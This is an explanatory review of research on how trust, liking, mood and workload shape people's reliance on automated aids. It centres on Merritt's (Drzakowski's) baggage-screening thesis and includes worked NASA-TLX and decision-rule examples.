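# Feeling, Workload and Trust in Automated Systems, and How They Affect Reliance

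## What trust, feeling, workload and reliance mean in studies of automation

Automation is technology that takes over work a person would otherwise do, such as gathering data, reaching a decision or controlling a machine. Autopilots, collision warnings and medical decision aids are examples. Most of these systems make mistakes, so a person usually works alongside them and decides when to use or overrule them. Researchers in psychology and engineering have studied these decisions for decades, mainly by examining how much people trust the machine. Fewer have studied whether people's feelings about the machine and how busy they are also matter. Researchers use the key terms in different ways, which explains some of the apparent disagreements between studies.

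### A baggage screener with a weapon detector

Drzakowski's (2005) master's thesis at Michigan State University, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, covers most of these concepts in a single experiment. Drzakowski later published as Stephanie Merritt, whose work on liking and mood is central to this field. In the experiment, 253 undergraduates acted as airport baggage screeners. For 20 minutes, each student looked at X-ray images of suitcases, 30 percent of which held a gun or a knife, and chose to search or clear each bag. Students gained 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. They gained 25 for clearing a harmless bag, lost 25 for a needless search, and lost 10 for every minute that passed. They could also switch on an "Automatic Weapons Detector", which took five seconds to scan a bag and then recommended a search or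 a clear. For some students, the detector was right 85 percent of the time. For the others, it was right 65 percent of the time and failed with an error message on about a quarter of the bags.

The student decides whether to switch the detector on and whether to check its recommendation, which Drzakowski called monitoring. She measured the first decision as the share of bags that a student scanned with the detector before judging them. Nobody can observe checking directly, so she measured it as the share of the detector's wrong recommendations that the student overruled. This measure is imperfect because a student who studies a murky image and still misses the knife gets the same score as one who never looked, and Drzakowski's students did overrule wrong recommendations less often on difficult images than on easy ones.

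### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behavior

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The screener's goal is to earn points, but they cannot be sure what a bag contains and lose 100 points if the detector wrongly clears a gun.

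Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. The most widely used definition at the time described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention, and some researchers equated it with the risky behavior itself. Lee and See chose their definition because of a chain of influence described by the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances permit. For example, a screener has seen the detector get most bags right (a belief), trusts it (an attitude), means to use it on the next bag (an intention) and presses the button (a behavior). Workload and self-confidence can also affect whether the screener presses the button. If "trust" meant pressing the button, a change in behavior caused by workload would look like a change in trust, and researchers could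 not study the effects of workload and trust separately.

Not every study follows this usage. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* divides trust into perception, intention and behavior, where behavior means reliance or compliance itself. So when a study reports that trust rose, the researchers may have asked people for a rating or only watched what they did.

Trust and use tend to go together. Drzakowski describes an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray with a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The correlation between operators' trust in an automatic pump and the time they left it on automatic was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But trust, as Lee and See put it, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". People can trust a system and still leave it off, since the gun may be obvious in the image or the five seconds may seem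 too long. Drzakowski's students switched the detector on more often for difficult images than for easy ones, although the detector was the same throughout.

People can also use a system without trusting it. Because few students in the thesis chose to use the detector, Drzakowski changed the procedure partway through so that it ran on every bag for the remaining half of the sample. These students' trust ratings did not differ reliably from those of the students who had a choice. In an older study of a simulated juice plant, operators handed more of the work to the automatic controls as their trust in those controls fell. Lee and Moray, who ran the study, suspected that many faults had occurred while operators were controlling the pumps by hand, which gave them a reason to try the automatic controls.

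### Reliance, compliance and the ways they go wrong

Research on alarms gives "reliance" a narrower meaning. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, explain it with a car that warns of vehicles in the driver's blind spot. The driver complies by pulling back from a lane change when the warning sounds, and relies on the system by changing lanes without checking the mirror when it is silent. Mayer and colleagues use "dependence" to cover both compliance and reliance.

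Researchers distinguish reliance from compliance because an alarm can fail in two ways: it can miss a hazard, or it can go off when there is none. They first expected misses to make people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence, and false alarms to make them less willing to comply when it sounds. In a later experiment that Mayer and colleagues describe, misses had the expected effect, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, so the two are not as independent as the separate terms suggest.

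Studies of AI advice mostly ignore the distinction between reliance and compliance and use "reliance" for following any advice. From here on, reliance has the broad sense of any observed behavior in which a person uses a system, hands it a task or acts on its output. Compliance is the part of reliance in which a person does what a system prompts or advises. Where an alarm study reports reliance in the narrow sense, this report describes it as people doing nothing while the alarm was silent.

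Lee and See use two older terms for reliance that goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, found high disuse in an X-ray screening task where people received advice from a machine and from what they believed was another person. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Overreliance is narrower than misuse and easier to count.

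Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system, which is an attitude, and how well the system performs. Overtrust is more trust than the performance warrants, and distrust is less. A person whose trust is well calibrated can still rely on the system too much. A screener may know that the detector is right on exactly 85 bags in 100 and still follow it on some of the other 15, because the error rate does not show which bags those are.

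Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments on AI-assisted decisions that objectively measured whether people relied on the advice appropriately, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a screener who accepts every recommendation from the 85 percent detector will be right on about 85 percent of bags while following every one of its errors.

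Counting agreement has a similar weakness, because a screener who would have searched the bag anyway agrees with the detector without using its advice. To avoid this problem, 20 of the studies had people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Researchers can then identify the cases where the person was wrong at first and switched to correct advice, and the cases where the person was right at first and rejected wrong advice. A 2023 paper introduced measures based on these cases, and about half of the 22 studies used measures of this kind.

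Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings cannot replace measures of appropriate reliance, since people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. The argument is sound, but the experiments behind it do not closely resemble real work, since 20 of the 22 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

### Mood, emotion and liking

Psychologists often use "affect" as the umbrella term for states that feel pleasant or unpleasant. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, reports a common but disputed distinction between emotions, which are responses to something in particular, such as fear of a tiger, and moods, which are more diffuse, last longer and often have no obvious trigger. One edition of the American psychiatric manual compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. The American Psychological Association, however, gives two definitions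 of mood, one of which is "a short-lived emotional state". Experimenters who play people a cheerful film clip and then measure their "mood" are therefore using a loosely defined term.

Liking is a feeling toward one particular system. Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, established the term in this research; the same idea appears in the 2005 thesis as "affect toward the automation". A screener who is in a bad mood after a poor night's sleep, and suddenly afraid on realizing that a gun got through, can still be fond of the detector, and only that fondness is liking.

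Merritt measures liking separately from trust. In the thesis, students rated their liking on statements such as "I liked using the AWD" and "I wish the AWD had never been created", and their trust on statements such as "I can depend on the AWD". The two sets overlap slightly. One liking item is "The AWD made me feel uncomfortable", and an item on the longer trust questionnaire is about feeling very uncomfortable when the detector made decisions that might affect the student's work. Some overlap is hard to avoid, since many theorists hold that trust is based partly on feeling (affective trust) and partly on judgments of competence (cognitive trust).

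### Workload and the NASA-TLX

Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treat workload as the burden a person bears to reach a given level of performance. They distinguish the workload a task imposes from the workload a person experiences. An experimenter can impose more workload on baggage screeners by speeding up the bags, but a practiced screener and a novice will experience the same speed differently. People who think they are overloaded may drop tasks or lower their standards even when the demands are objectively light.

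The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most common way to measure experienced workload. The procedure in NASA's manual has two parts. The person rates the task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor so that a higher number always means more load, which confuses some people, according to the manual. The person also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the task's workload. The number of times a scale is picked, from 0 to 5, is its weight. To get the overall score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the products and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

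Suppose a screener gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The score is 990 / 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, called the raw TLX. For this screener that gives 310 / 6, or about 52. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) found a similar gap in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, where seven people completed the full procedure after reading a chart and averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. Seven people are too few to say how large the gap usually is. Earlier comparisons found the raw version sometimes more sensitive than the full one,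 sometimes less and sometimes the same.

Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when both are called NASA-TLX scores. Drzakowski, for instance, kept the weights but used ratings from 1 to 9. Hart and Staveland themselves thought it was generally meaningless to compare absolute scores across different types of task, although people rank tasks by workload fairly consistently. The same total can also reflect different experiences. A 66 may come mostly from mental demand or mostly from frustration, and in the second case it is partly a measure of feeling.

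### Mediators, moderators and structural equation models

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. In Lee and See's chain, trust is a mediator because a screener's beliefs about the detector affect trust, which affects the intention to use it. If liking mediates the effect of trust on use, trust raises liking and liking raises use. Researchers usually test such a claim by checking how well trust predicts use once they hold liking statistically constant. If trust then predicts use less well, part of its effect may run through liking.

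A moderator changes the strength or direction of a relationship. Drzakowski expected self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task, to moderate the link between trust and use, so that the strength of that link would depend on how good students thought they were at spotting weapons unaided. Her data did not support this. A heavy workload might make people like the detector less and so use it less, in which case liking is the mediator. Workload might instead be a moderator, if a heavy load pushes people to use the detector whatever they think of it and so weakens the link between trust and use.

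A structural equation model estimates many such relationships at once. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows between the variables, usually treating several questionnaire items as imperfect measures of one underlying quantity, such as liking. Software then estimates the strength of each relationship and measures how closely the correlations implied by the diagram match those in the data. A close match does not show that the arrows point the right way, because a diagram with one arrow reversed may fit just as well.

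In her thesis, Drzakowski predicted that students who liked the detector would use it more, but she measured liking after the task. The students whose detector ran on every bag liked it more than those who could leave it off, and she thought the difference in use was the likely reason. She had not assigned students to the two groups at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, when people rate a system only after using it, the ratings alone can't show whether they used it because they liked it or came to like it through use.

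## Theories of how feeling and workload could change reliance

Researchers have proposed several ways that feeling or workload could change how people use a machine. Each implies a result that an experiment could look for, and some imply opposite results.

### Trust in colleagues and trust in machines

Automation researchers took the distinction between cognitive and affective trust from studies of people at work. In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, McAllister (1995) based cognitive trust on a manager's belief that a colleague is competent and dependable, and affective trust on an emotional bond between them.

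McAllister expected cognitive trust to develop before affective trust. A manager may see a colleague's offer of help as an attempt to win favor until the colleague has proved reliable, and only later see it as kindness. Once affective trust has formed, it can outlast the evidence that first supported it, because the manager explains away the colleague's lapses and no longer questions their motives.

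He tested these ideas on 194 managers and professionals recruited through an executive business program in southern California. Students and graduates of the program each nominated one colleague they worked well with and one they worked with less well, so the sample included some strained relationships. One of the cognitive questions was whether the colleague's track record gave any reason to doubt their competence, and one of the affective questions was whether both people would feel a sense of loss if one of them moved to another job. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.63, but a model that separated them fitted the answers significantly better than a model that treated them as one. Managers with more affective trust in a colleague reported helping that colleague more and noticing more readily when the colleague was in difficulty.

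McAllister had also predicted that managers with high cognitive trust in a colleague would monitor that colleague less. This prediction is the closest to the question of whether people monitor a machine. He could not test it because answers about monitoring matched answers about cognitive trust so closely that he could not treat them as different things, and he dropped the monitoring questions. One of his trust questions itself mentioned monitoring.

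Others doubt that his affective trust has much to do with feeling. In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) argue that it consists mostly of beliefs about a relationship, such as the belief that a colleague would respond caringly to a problem. They would reserve the term for trust based on emotions and moods, including moods that have nothing to do with the colleague. They also cite an analysis of research on teams in which the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.76, which leads them to question whether the questionnaires measure two different things.

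A machine can't return a user's concern, so applying the idea to technology means replacing the emotional bond with something else. In their 2000 theory of trust in computers, Madsen and Gregor replaced it with faith and personal attachment. Faith is confidence that the system will cope with situations in which the user has never seen it work. Personal attachment includes liking the system and preferring to use it. Cognitive trust, in their theory, is the user's judgment that the system is reliable, competent and understandable. According to *Human Computer trust*, Aalto University's summary of the questionnaire they built on the theory, the affective parts were the strongest indicators of trust, although nobody had reported a full validation. Madsen and Gregor count liking as part of trust, so in their theory it cannot mediate between trust and use, whereas it could in Merritt's work.

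Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, propose that feeling follows belief when online shoppers use software agents that recommend products. A shopper first judges that the agent is competent (cognitive trust), then feels comfortable relying on it (emotional trust), and that feeling leads to the intention to use it. In their data, cognitive trust affected shoppers' intention to let the agent decide for them only through emotional trust. It affected their intention to use the agent as an aid both directly and through emotional trust. The difference makes sense, since a shopper who only wants suggestions can still reject a bad one.

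If this theory is right, two people who think a system is equally competent but feel differently about depending on it will rely on it to different degrees, especially when they hand over the whole decision. The theory would be wrong if comfort did not help predict reliance after accounting for perceived competence. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, which examined trust between colleagues, gives some reason to expect a weak effect. High cognitive trust could mostly make up for low affective trust when people decided whether to rely on a coworker, but not when they decided whether to confide in one. Following a weapon detector is much closer to relying than to confiding. However, both studies measured intentions, not behavior.

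### Lee and See's three routes to trust

Lee and See treat feeling as one of three ways people come to trust automation. Another is analysis, in which a screener reasons from evidence, such as the detector being right on 34 of the last 40 bags and the 100-point penalty for missing a gun. Lee and See doubt that people do this much, because even expert decision makers seldom calculate and compare every option.

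People using the analogical route judge a system by its category or reputation. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the delay. The affective route depends on the feelings that arise when a system meets or violates expectations. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds, its smells and the color of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computers took him away from those cues.

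In Lee and See's model, feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. Feeling can also guide behavior when no rule fits the situation and when people lack the mental capacity for a calculated choice. If the model is right, liking for a system should predict reliance more strongly among busy people than among people with time to think. An experimenter could test this by giving half the participants a second task and comparing the link between liking and reliance in the two groups. An equally strong link in both groups, or a weaker one in the busy group, would be evidence against the model.

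Lee and See's evidence that feeling matters comes mostly from studies of the brain. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can still reason well but make poor decisions. In a gambling game, healthy players showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of emotion, before making risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they recognized them as risky. Patients with the damage played much worse. Lee and See infer that emotional reactions may also be critical to decisions about automation, but the gambling game didn't involve an automated aid. Another study they cite suggests that people respond differently to machines. In a simple game of trust, two brain regions became active when a human partner cooperated, but only one of them did when a computer partner cooperated.

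### How a mood gets into a judgment

A person's mood usually has nothing to do with the automated system, so it is less obvious why it would change their opinion of the system. In early experiments, psychologists showed people happy or sad films, or had them work in a hot and crowded room, and found that this changed how much they liked other people. The psychologist Joseph Forgas published the affect infusion model in 1995 to predict when moods will influence judgments in this way.

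Forgas distinguishes four ways of making a judgment. In direct access, a person retrieves an opinion they already hold. In motivated processing, they look for support for a conclusion they already want. Mood has little influence on either. In heuristic processing, they take a shortcut, such as inferring that something is probably good because they feel good. In substantive processing, they work through new information and relate it to what they remember. Mood influences the resulting judgment because a cheerful person remembers more good things and interprets ambiguous events more favorably.

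One surprising consequence is that thinking hard about something does not protect people's judgment from their mood, and may even give mood more ways to affect it. *Affective influences on interpersonal perceptions* (Forgas, 1991) reported that mood affected judgments of other people, from simple interpretations of behavior to demanding questions about its causes.

Mood should matter when an automated system is new and complex. A student using the weapon detector for the first time has no stored opinion of it to recall, unlike a screener who has used it for five years, and has little reason to want a particular verdict. The evidence is also ambiguous, since a search that finds nothing may mean that the detector was wrong or that the student overlooked the knife. Merritt used this argument to predict that users' moods would affect their trust.

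According to the model, a cheerful film clip should raise new users' trust in a system but have little effect on experienced users' trust. If the clip affected both groups equally, or neither, the model would be wrong in this setting. The model makes no clear prediction about workload, because a busy person probably switches from substantive to heuristic processing, and mood can affect judgment through either.

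Norbert Schwarz proposed a simpler explanation, called feelings as information. People often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and they mistake the mood they are already in for a reaction to the thing. When they notice where the mood came from, they stop treating it as information. In a well-known experiment, Schwarz and Gerald Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days and ask how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Later surveys of far more people found little effect of weather on life satisfaction, which weakens the experiment's support for the theory.

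Forgas's heuristic route works the same way as Schwarz's account, but his substantive route does not. A gloomy student who has already recalled several bad experiences with computers will still have them in mind after learning that the film clip caused the gloom. An experimenter could test for the substantive route by showing everyone a sad clip and telling half of them that it tends to lower mood. Schwarz's account predicts that the drop in trust will disappear in the half who were told. If some of it remained, that would favor the substantive route. If it all disappeared, the affect infusion model could still be right, because participants might have been using the heuristic route.

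Liking should behave differently from mood in such an experiment, because people who ask why they like the detector will attribute the feeling to the detector itself and have no reason to discount it. Liking could therefore still matter even if an induced mood stops mattering once people notice its source.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 model divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, also called propensity to trust. Situational trust depends on circumstances, including the person's mood, self-confidence and workload. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, both before and through using it. In this model, a screener's trust in the same detector can differ between a quiet morning and a busy afternoon, even if the detector performs identically.

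In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory start from similar ideas. They propose that people draw on general beliefs about machines when they know little about a system, and that these beliefs matter less as people learn more about it. They therefore expect propensity to trust to predict reliance better on the first 10 bags than on the last 10.

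A general tendency to trust automation does not necessarily make people monitor it carelessly. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people with a strong tendency to trust automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people with a weak tendency caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

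The Air Force researchers also argue that trust is not the only attitude that leads people to use a system. Lee and Moray had argued more specifically in 1994 that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the task themselves, and tend to use the automation when trust is higher and work by hand when self-confidence is higher. This explains why trust alone predicts use imperfectly. In an example from Lee and See, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

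Suppose a screener rates their trust in the detector at 6 out of 10 and their confidence in their own judgment at 7. The difference is 6 − 7 = −1, so they judge the bag without the detector. Liking for the detector could be added to this sum. If liking runs from −3 to 3 and each step counts for half a point, a screener with the same ratings and a liking of 3 gets 6 − 7 + 1.5 = 0.5 and switches the detector on.

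A workload term could push in either direction. If the detector saves effort, a heavy load might add 2 points. But a busy screener may feel that they can't spare the five seconds a scan takes, in which case the load might subtract 2 points. With weights chosen only for illustration, the possibilities are:

| Screener | Trust | Self-confidence | Added term | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
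| Neutral and unhurried | 6 | 7 | 0 | −1 | Judges alone |
| Likes the detector | 6 | 7 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Uses detector |
| Dislikes the detector | 6 | 7 | −1.5 | −2.5 | Judges alone |
| Busy, detector saves effort | 6 | 7 | +2 | +1 | Uses detector |
| Busy, detector costs time | 6 | 7 | −2 | −3 | Judges alone |

Feeling and workload could also have these effects without an added term. Fondness might raise the screener's trust from 6 to 8, and a heavy load might lower their self-confidence from 7 to 5. Either change moves the difference between trust and self-confidence from −1 to +1, so the original comparison explains the choice. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to measure trust and self-confidence close to the moment of choice. An added term is necessary only if people with the same trust and self-confidence still choose differently when their liking or workload differs.

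By the same arithmetic, liking can change only close decisions, so the effects of feeling may be hard to find. Someone with trust of 9 and self-confidence of 3 will use the detector even if they dislike it intensely (9 − 3 − 1.5 = 4.5). Lee and See add that reliance has inertia, so people do not switch every time the balance shifts slightly. But they also point out that people who start by using a system see more of its successes and may come to trust it more, while those who start by working by hand learn little about it. A mood that changed the first few decisions could therefore affect reliance long after it had passed.

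### Saving effort or running out of capacity

There are two common explanations of why busy people might rely more on automation. The effort-saving explanation is that they hand tasks to the machine to save effort. The capacity explanation is that their attention is limited, and when other tasks use it up they cannot examine the machine's work.

Both accounts predict that people will use the detector more when they are busy. They may choose it to save themselves work, or accept its answer because they have no attention left to form their own. The accounts differ on what happens when the detector is wrong. Suppose it errs on 15 bags in 100, and an unhurried screener uses it on 40 bags and overrules half of its errors. When the same screener is busy, they use it on 80 bags, but their trust rating stays at 6.

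| Situation | Bags scanned | Detector errors | Errors overruled | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 40 | 6 | 3 (half) | 3 |
| Heavy load, saving effort | 80 | 12 | 6 (half) | 6 |
| Heavy load, short of capacity | 80 | 12 | 3 (a quarter) | 9 |

Both accounts predict that the screener will accept a greater number of errors, because they use the detector more. Only the capacity account predicts that the screener will overrule a smaller share of errors while trusting the detector as much as before. A study that reports only the number of accepted errors therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts. A study that does not measure trust cannot distinguish them either, because people who have come to trust a system more may also check it less.

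This test works only if the effort-saving account applies just to handing tasks over. Checking takes effort too, and a busy person might decide to skip it. Neville Moray argued that checking a reliable machine only occasionally can be the best policy, because it balances the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Someone following this policy would also miss more errors when busy, with no change in trust. A larger penalty for misses could separate the two explanations. If the penalty for missing a gun were 500 points instead of 100, a person who was saving effort could start checking again, but a person with no attention to spare could not.

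In the experiments that Lee and See review, people responsible for several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, whereas people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. The result held for experienced pilots and when failures were rare. Lee and See suggest that excessive trust was partly responsible, because people who trust the machine check it less, see fewer failures and then trust it more. A shortage of mental capacity would produce much the same result.

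The results of another experiment are hard to explain by mental capacity alone. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine display. Some of them took over the engine display for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, their workload was the same as before, but they caught many more of its failures than people who had never taken over. They may have become warier of the automation, or the practice may have made the display easier to check.

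Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Overloaded minds and machines*, extend the idea of limited capacity to AI. People fail when a task exceeds their working memory, the small amount of information they can hold in mind at once, and AI systems fail when a task exceeds their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. Wang and colleagues propose shifting work between the person and the AI as their loads change, including in medicine and aviation, which should produce better results than a fixed division of work. But because people's capacity is limited, the AI would take on more work when the person was least able to catch its mistakes. If the harm from those missed mistakes outweighed the benefit of shifting work, a fixed division would do better.

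### What would count against each theory

| Theory | Prediction | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and affective trust | Comfort with a system predicts reliance among people who think it equally competent | Comfort predicts nothing once competence ratings are known |
| Lee and See's three routes | Liking predicts reliance more strongly under load | The link is as strong, or stronger, without load |
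| Affect infusion | Mood changes trust in new systems more than in familiar ones | Mood changes both equally, or neither |
| Feelings as information | The effect of mood disappears when people notice its source | The effect remains |
| Three layers of trust | Propensity to trust matters less with experience | Its influence stays constant |
| Trust against self-confidence | Liking and workload matter only by changing trust or self-confidence | People with equal trust and self-confidence choose differently when liking or workload differs |
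| Effort-saving | Busy people use the system more and overrule the same share of its errors | The share falls while trust is steady |
| Capacity | Busy people overrule a smaller share of errors, even with steady trust and higher stakes | The share holds steady, or recovers when the stakes rise |

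## Merritt's studies that measure users' feelings toward an automated aid

Merritt's early studies are relevant to several of these predictions. Her 2005 thesis, written as Drzakowski, is the most informative because she measured trust, liking and workload in one experiment and compared how well each predicted students' use of the weapon detector and their success in catching its errors.

### What the students did and rated

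Before the 20-minute screening task, the 253 students practiced for a minute without the detector. Drzakowski then gave them false scores to raise or lower their self-confidence. She told about half of them, chosen at random, that they had judged 90 percent of the practice bags correctly, and told the others 45 percent. The students then rated their self-confidence and answered five questions about whether the task was harder than they would have liked.

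She then told each student truthfully how accurate their version of the detector was. She also told students with the 85 percent version that it always gave the same answer for the same bag, and students with the 65 percent version that it might not. In some students' instructions, she called the detector "your automated assistant" instead of the "Automatic Weapon Detector", hoping the friendlier name would make them like it more. After a one-minute demonstration, the students rated their trust in the detector. They rated their trust again at the end of the task, and she then asked for the first time how much they liked the detector and how heavy their workload had been.

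Students who had a choice switched the detector on for only about 16 percent of bags, and 18 of them never used it. This left too little data on how well they caught its errors, since a student who saw 100 bags and used the better detector on 16 of them would have received only two or three wrong recommendations. Merritt's results on use therefore come from the 129 students who had a choice, and her results on catching errors come from the 124 whose detector ran on every bag. She could not check whether the students who chose the detector most often were also the ones who missed its errors.

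Leaving the detector off was often sensible. Among students who could choose whether to use it, those who used it more scored fewer points (a correlation of −0.23), and heavy users of the 65 percent detector fell further behind than heavy users of the 85 percent detector. A feeling that led students to use the detector more would therefore not have helped them on this task.

### Liking and the use of the detector

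Liking predicted use better than anything else in the thesis. These are the correlations, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant:

| What students rated | When | Correlation with use | Correlation with catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the detector | After the task | 0.61* | −0.38* |
| Trust in the detector | Before the task | 0.30* | −0.14 |
| Faith that it would cope with new situations | Before the task | 0.28* | −0.08 |
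| General trust in machines | Before the task | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Wish for an easier task | Before the task | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Self-confidence | Before the task | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | Before the task | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | Before the task | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Based on the squared correlations, liking accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in use, and trust before the task accounts for 9 percent. When Drzakowski used trust and liking together to predict use, trust was no longer a significant predictor.

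The comparison favored liking, so this result is weaker support than it appears for the idea that trust affects use only by way of liking. She does not say which trust ratings she used, but her figures match those from before the task. Trust was therefore used to predict what students would do over the next 20 minutes, while liking was measured after they had done it. Trust ratings from after the task predicted use somewhat better, with a standardized coefficient of 0.39, but still less well than liking.

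It is also unclear how far students distinguished liking from trust. In the text of the thesis, liking and trust after the task have a correlation of 0.74, and Drzakowski warns that such closely related measures are hard to separate. In one of her tables this correlation is 0.27, but the higher figure is more believable because the table's entries for trust after the task are probably wrong. The correlation between trust before and after the task is 0.26 in the table, but in the text it is 0.52 for the students with a choice and 0.35 for the others. Since the two groups had similar average trust, the correlation for all students should lie between those last two figures.

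Random error in questionnaires makes correlations look weaker than they are, and correcting for it would raise the correlation of 0.74 to about 0.80. Of the 36 trust questions that students answered after the task, 34 also seemed to measure one underlying attitude. None of the analyses in her appendices combines the liking and trust questions to test whether the liking questions form a separate group.

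Later researchers have continued to measure liking separately, though not always for theoretical reasons. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, a study of people working with a robot, used Merritt's questionnaires on trust, propensity to trust and liking. It included the liking questions partly because they were the only part of her set that it would otherwise have left out. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the six-item trust questionnaire Merritt published in 2011 covers not only general trust but also the user's beliefs about the system's ability and benevolence.

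### Did liking come before use?

Because Drzakowski measured liking only after the task, she tested whether using the detector had caused it. If it had, she reasoned, the effect should have been stronger for students with the 85 percent detector, which helped them more. But the link between use and liking was about equally strong with both detectors, and she took this as evidence that liking came first.

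The argument is weak because it assumes that people grow fond of a system only by noticing that it works. They may also like a detector, even an inaccurate one, because it has become familiar, or because they chose to use it and want to believe that they chose well. Also, 129 students divided between two detectors are too few to rule out a moderate difference in the strength of the link.

Her data support a better argument for her conclusion than the one she made. Among students with a choice, each additional 10 percent of bags scanned was associated with about 0.24 more points of liking on a five-point scale. If use had caused all of that difference, forcing students to scan every bag, instead of the usual 16 percent, should have raised liking by about 2 points (8.4 × 0.24). Her test statistic implies an increase of only about 0.3 points. Exposure to the detector therefore seems to explain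 a small part of the correlation between use and liking.

Even this argument has gaps. Students were not randomly assigned, and people may come to like a machine they chose to use more than one they could not switch off. One of the liking statements, about being glad to have the *option* of using the detector, also made little sense for students who had no such option.

A third possibility is that something else caused both liking and use. A student whose first few scans each found a hidden knife would probably like the detector and keep using it, while another student with the same detector might get two wrong answers at the start, come to dislike it and stop. Liking would then predict use without causing it. Measuring liking several times during the task would have let Merritt check whether a change in liking came before a change in use.

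An experiment that changes liking directly would be better still, and calling the aid "your automated assistant" was an attempt at one. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had found that people liked a computer more when the experimenters called it a "teammate". In the thesis, students who read about an "assistant" gave it an average liking rating of 3.04, against 2.87 for the others. The difference of 0.18 standard deviations is small and was not statistically significant. An experimenter would need about 970 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

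Drzakowski suggested that one page of instructions was too weak to change how students felt. Any early liking may also have faded, because students rated how much they liked the machine only after seeing it succeed and fail for 20 minutes. Either way, the thesis contains no experimental evidence that liking changes use.

The thesis raises a problem for the theory that people weigh their trust in a machine against their self-confidence. The false feedback changed students' self-confidence, from an average of 3.20 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, but self-confidence had almost no relationship with use. If liking influenced the choice, it did so among people whose trust and self-confidence were similar, which the theory does not allow. This is only a hint, because liking was measured late.

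### Liking and missed errors

Among the students whose detector ran on every bag, those who liked it more overruled a smaller share of its wrong recommendations (correlation −0.38). Trust before the task did not predict catching errors, but higher trust after the task predicted catching fewer of them (coefficient −0.36). If liking a machine causes people to check it less, making it more pleasant could make its errors more dangerous.

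The thesis is inconsistent about the direction of this result. One passage of the discussion concludes that people who dislike a system they have to use "may avoid monitoring it rather than expending extra effort" on catching its errors, but a negative correlation means that students who disliked the detector caught more of its errors. The abstract also describes the effects of trust and liking on monitoring as positive. The conclusion correctly says that people high in trust or liking were less likely to monitor the system.

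Cause and effect are again uncertain, because catching many errors may have made students less fond of the detector. However, the screen showed every student after each bag whether their decision had been correct, so students who followed a wrong recommendation also found out about it. This makes the reverse explanation less convincing than it would be in a task without feedback. It remains possible, because a student who spots a gun that the detector missed may think worse of it than a student who missed the gun too.

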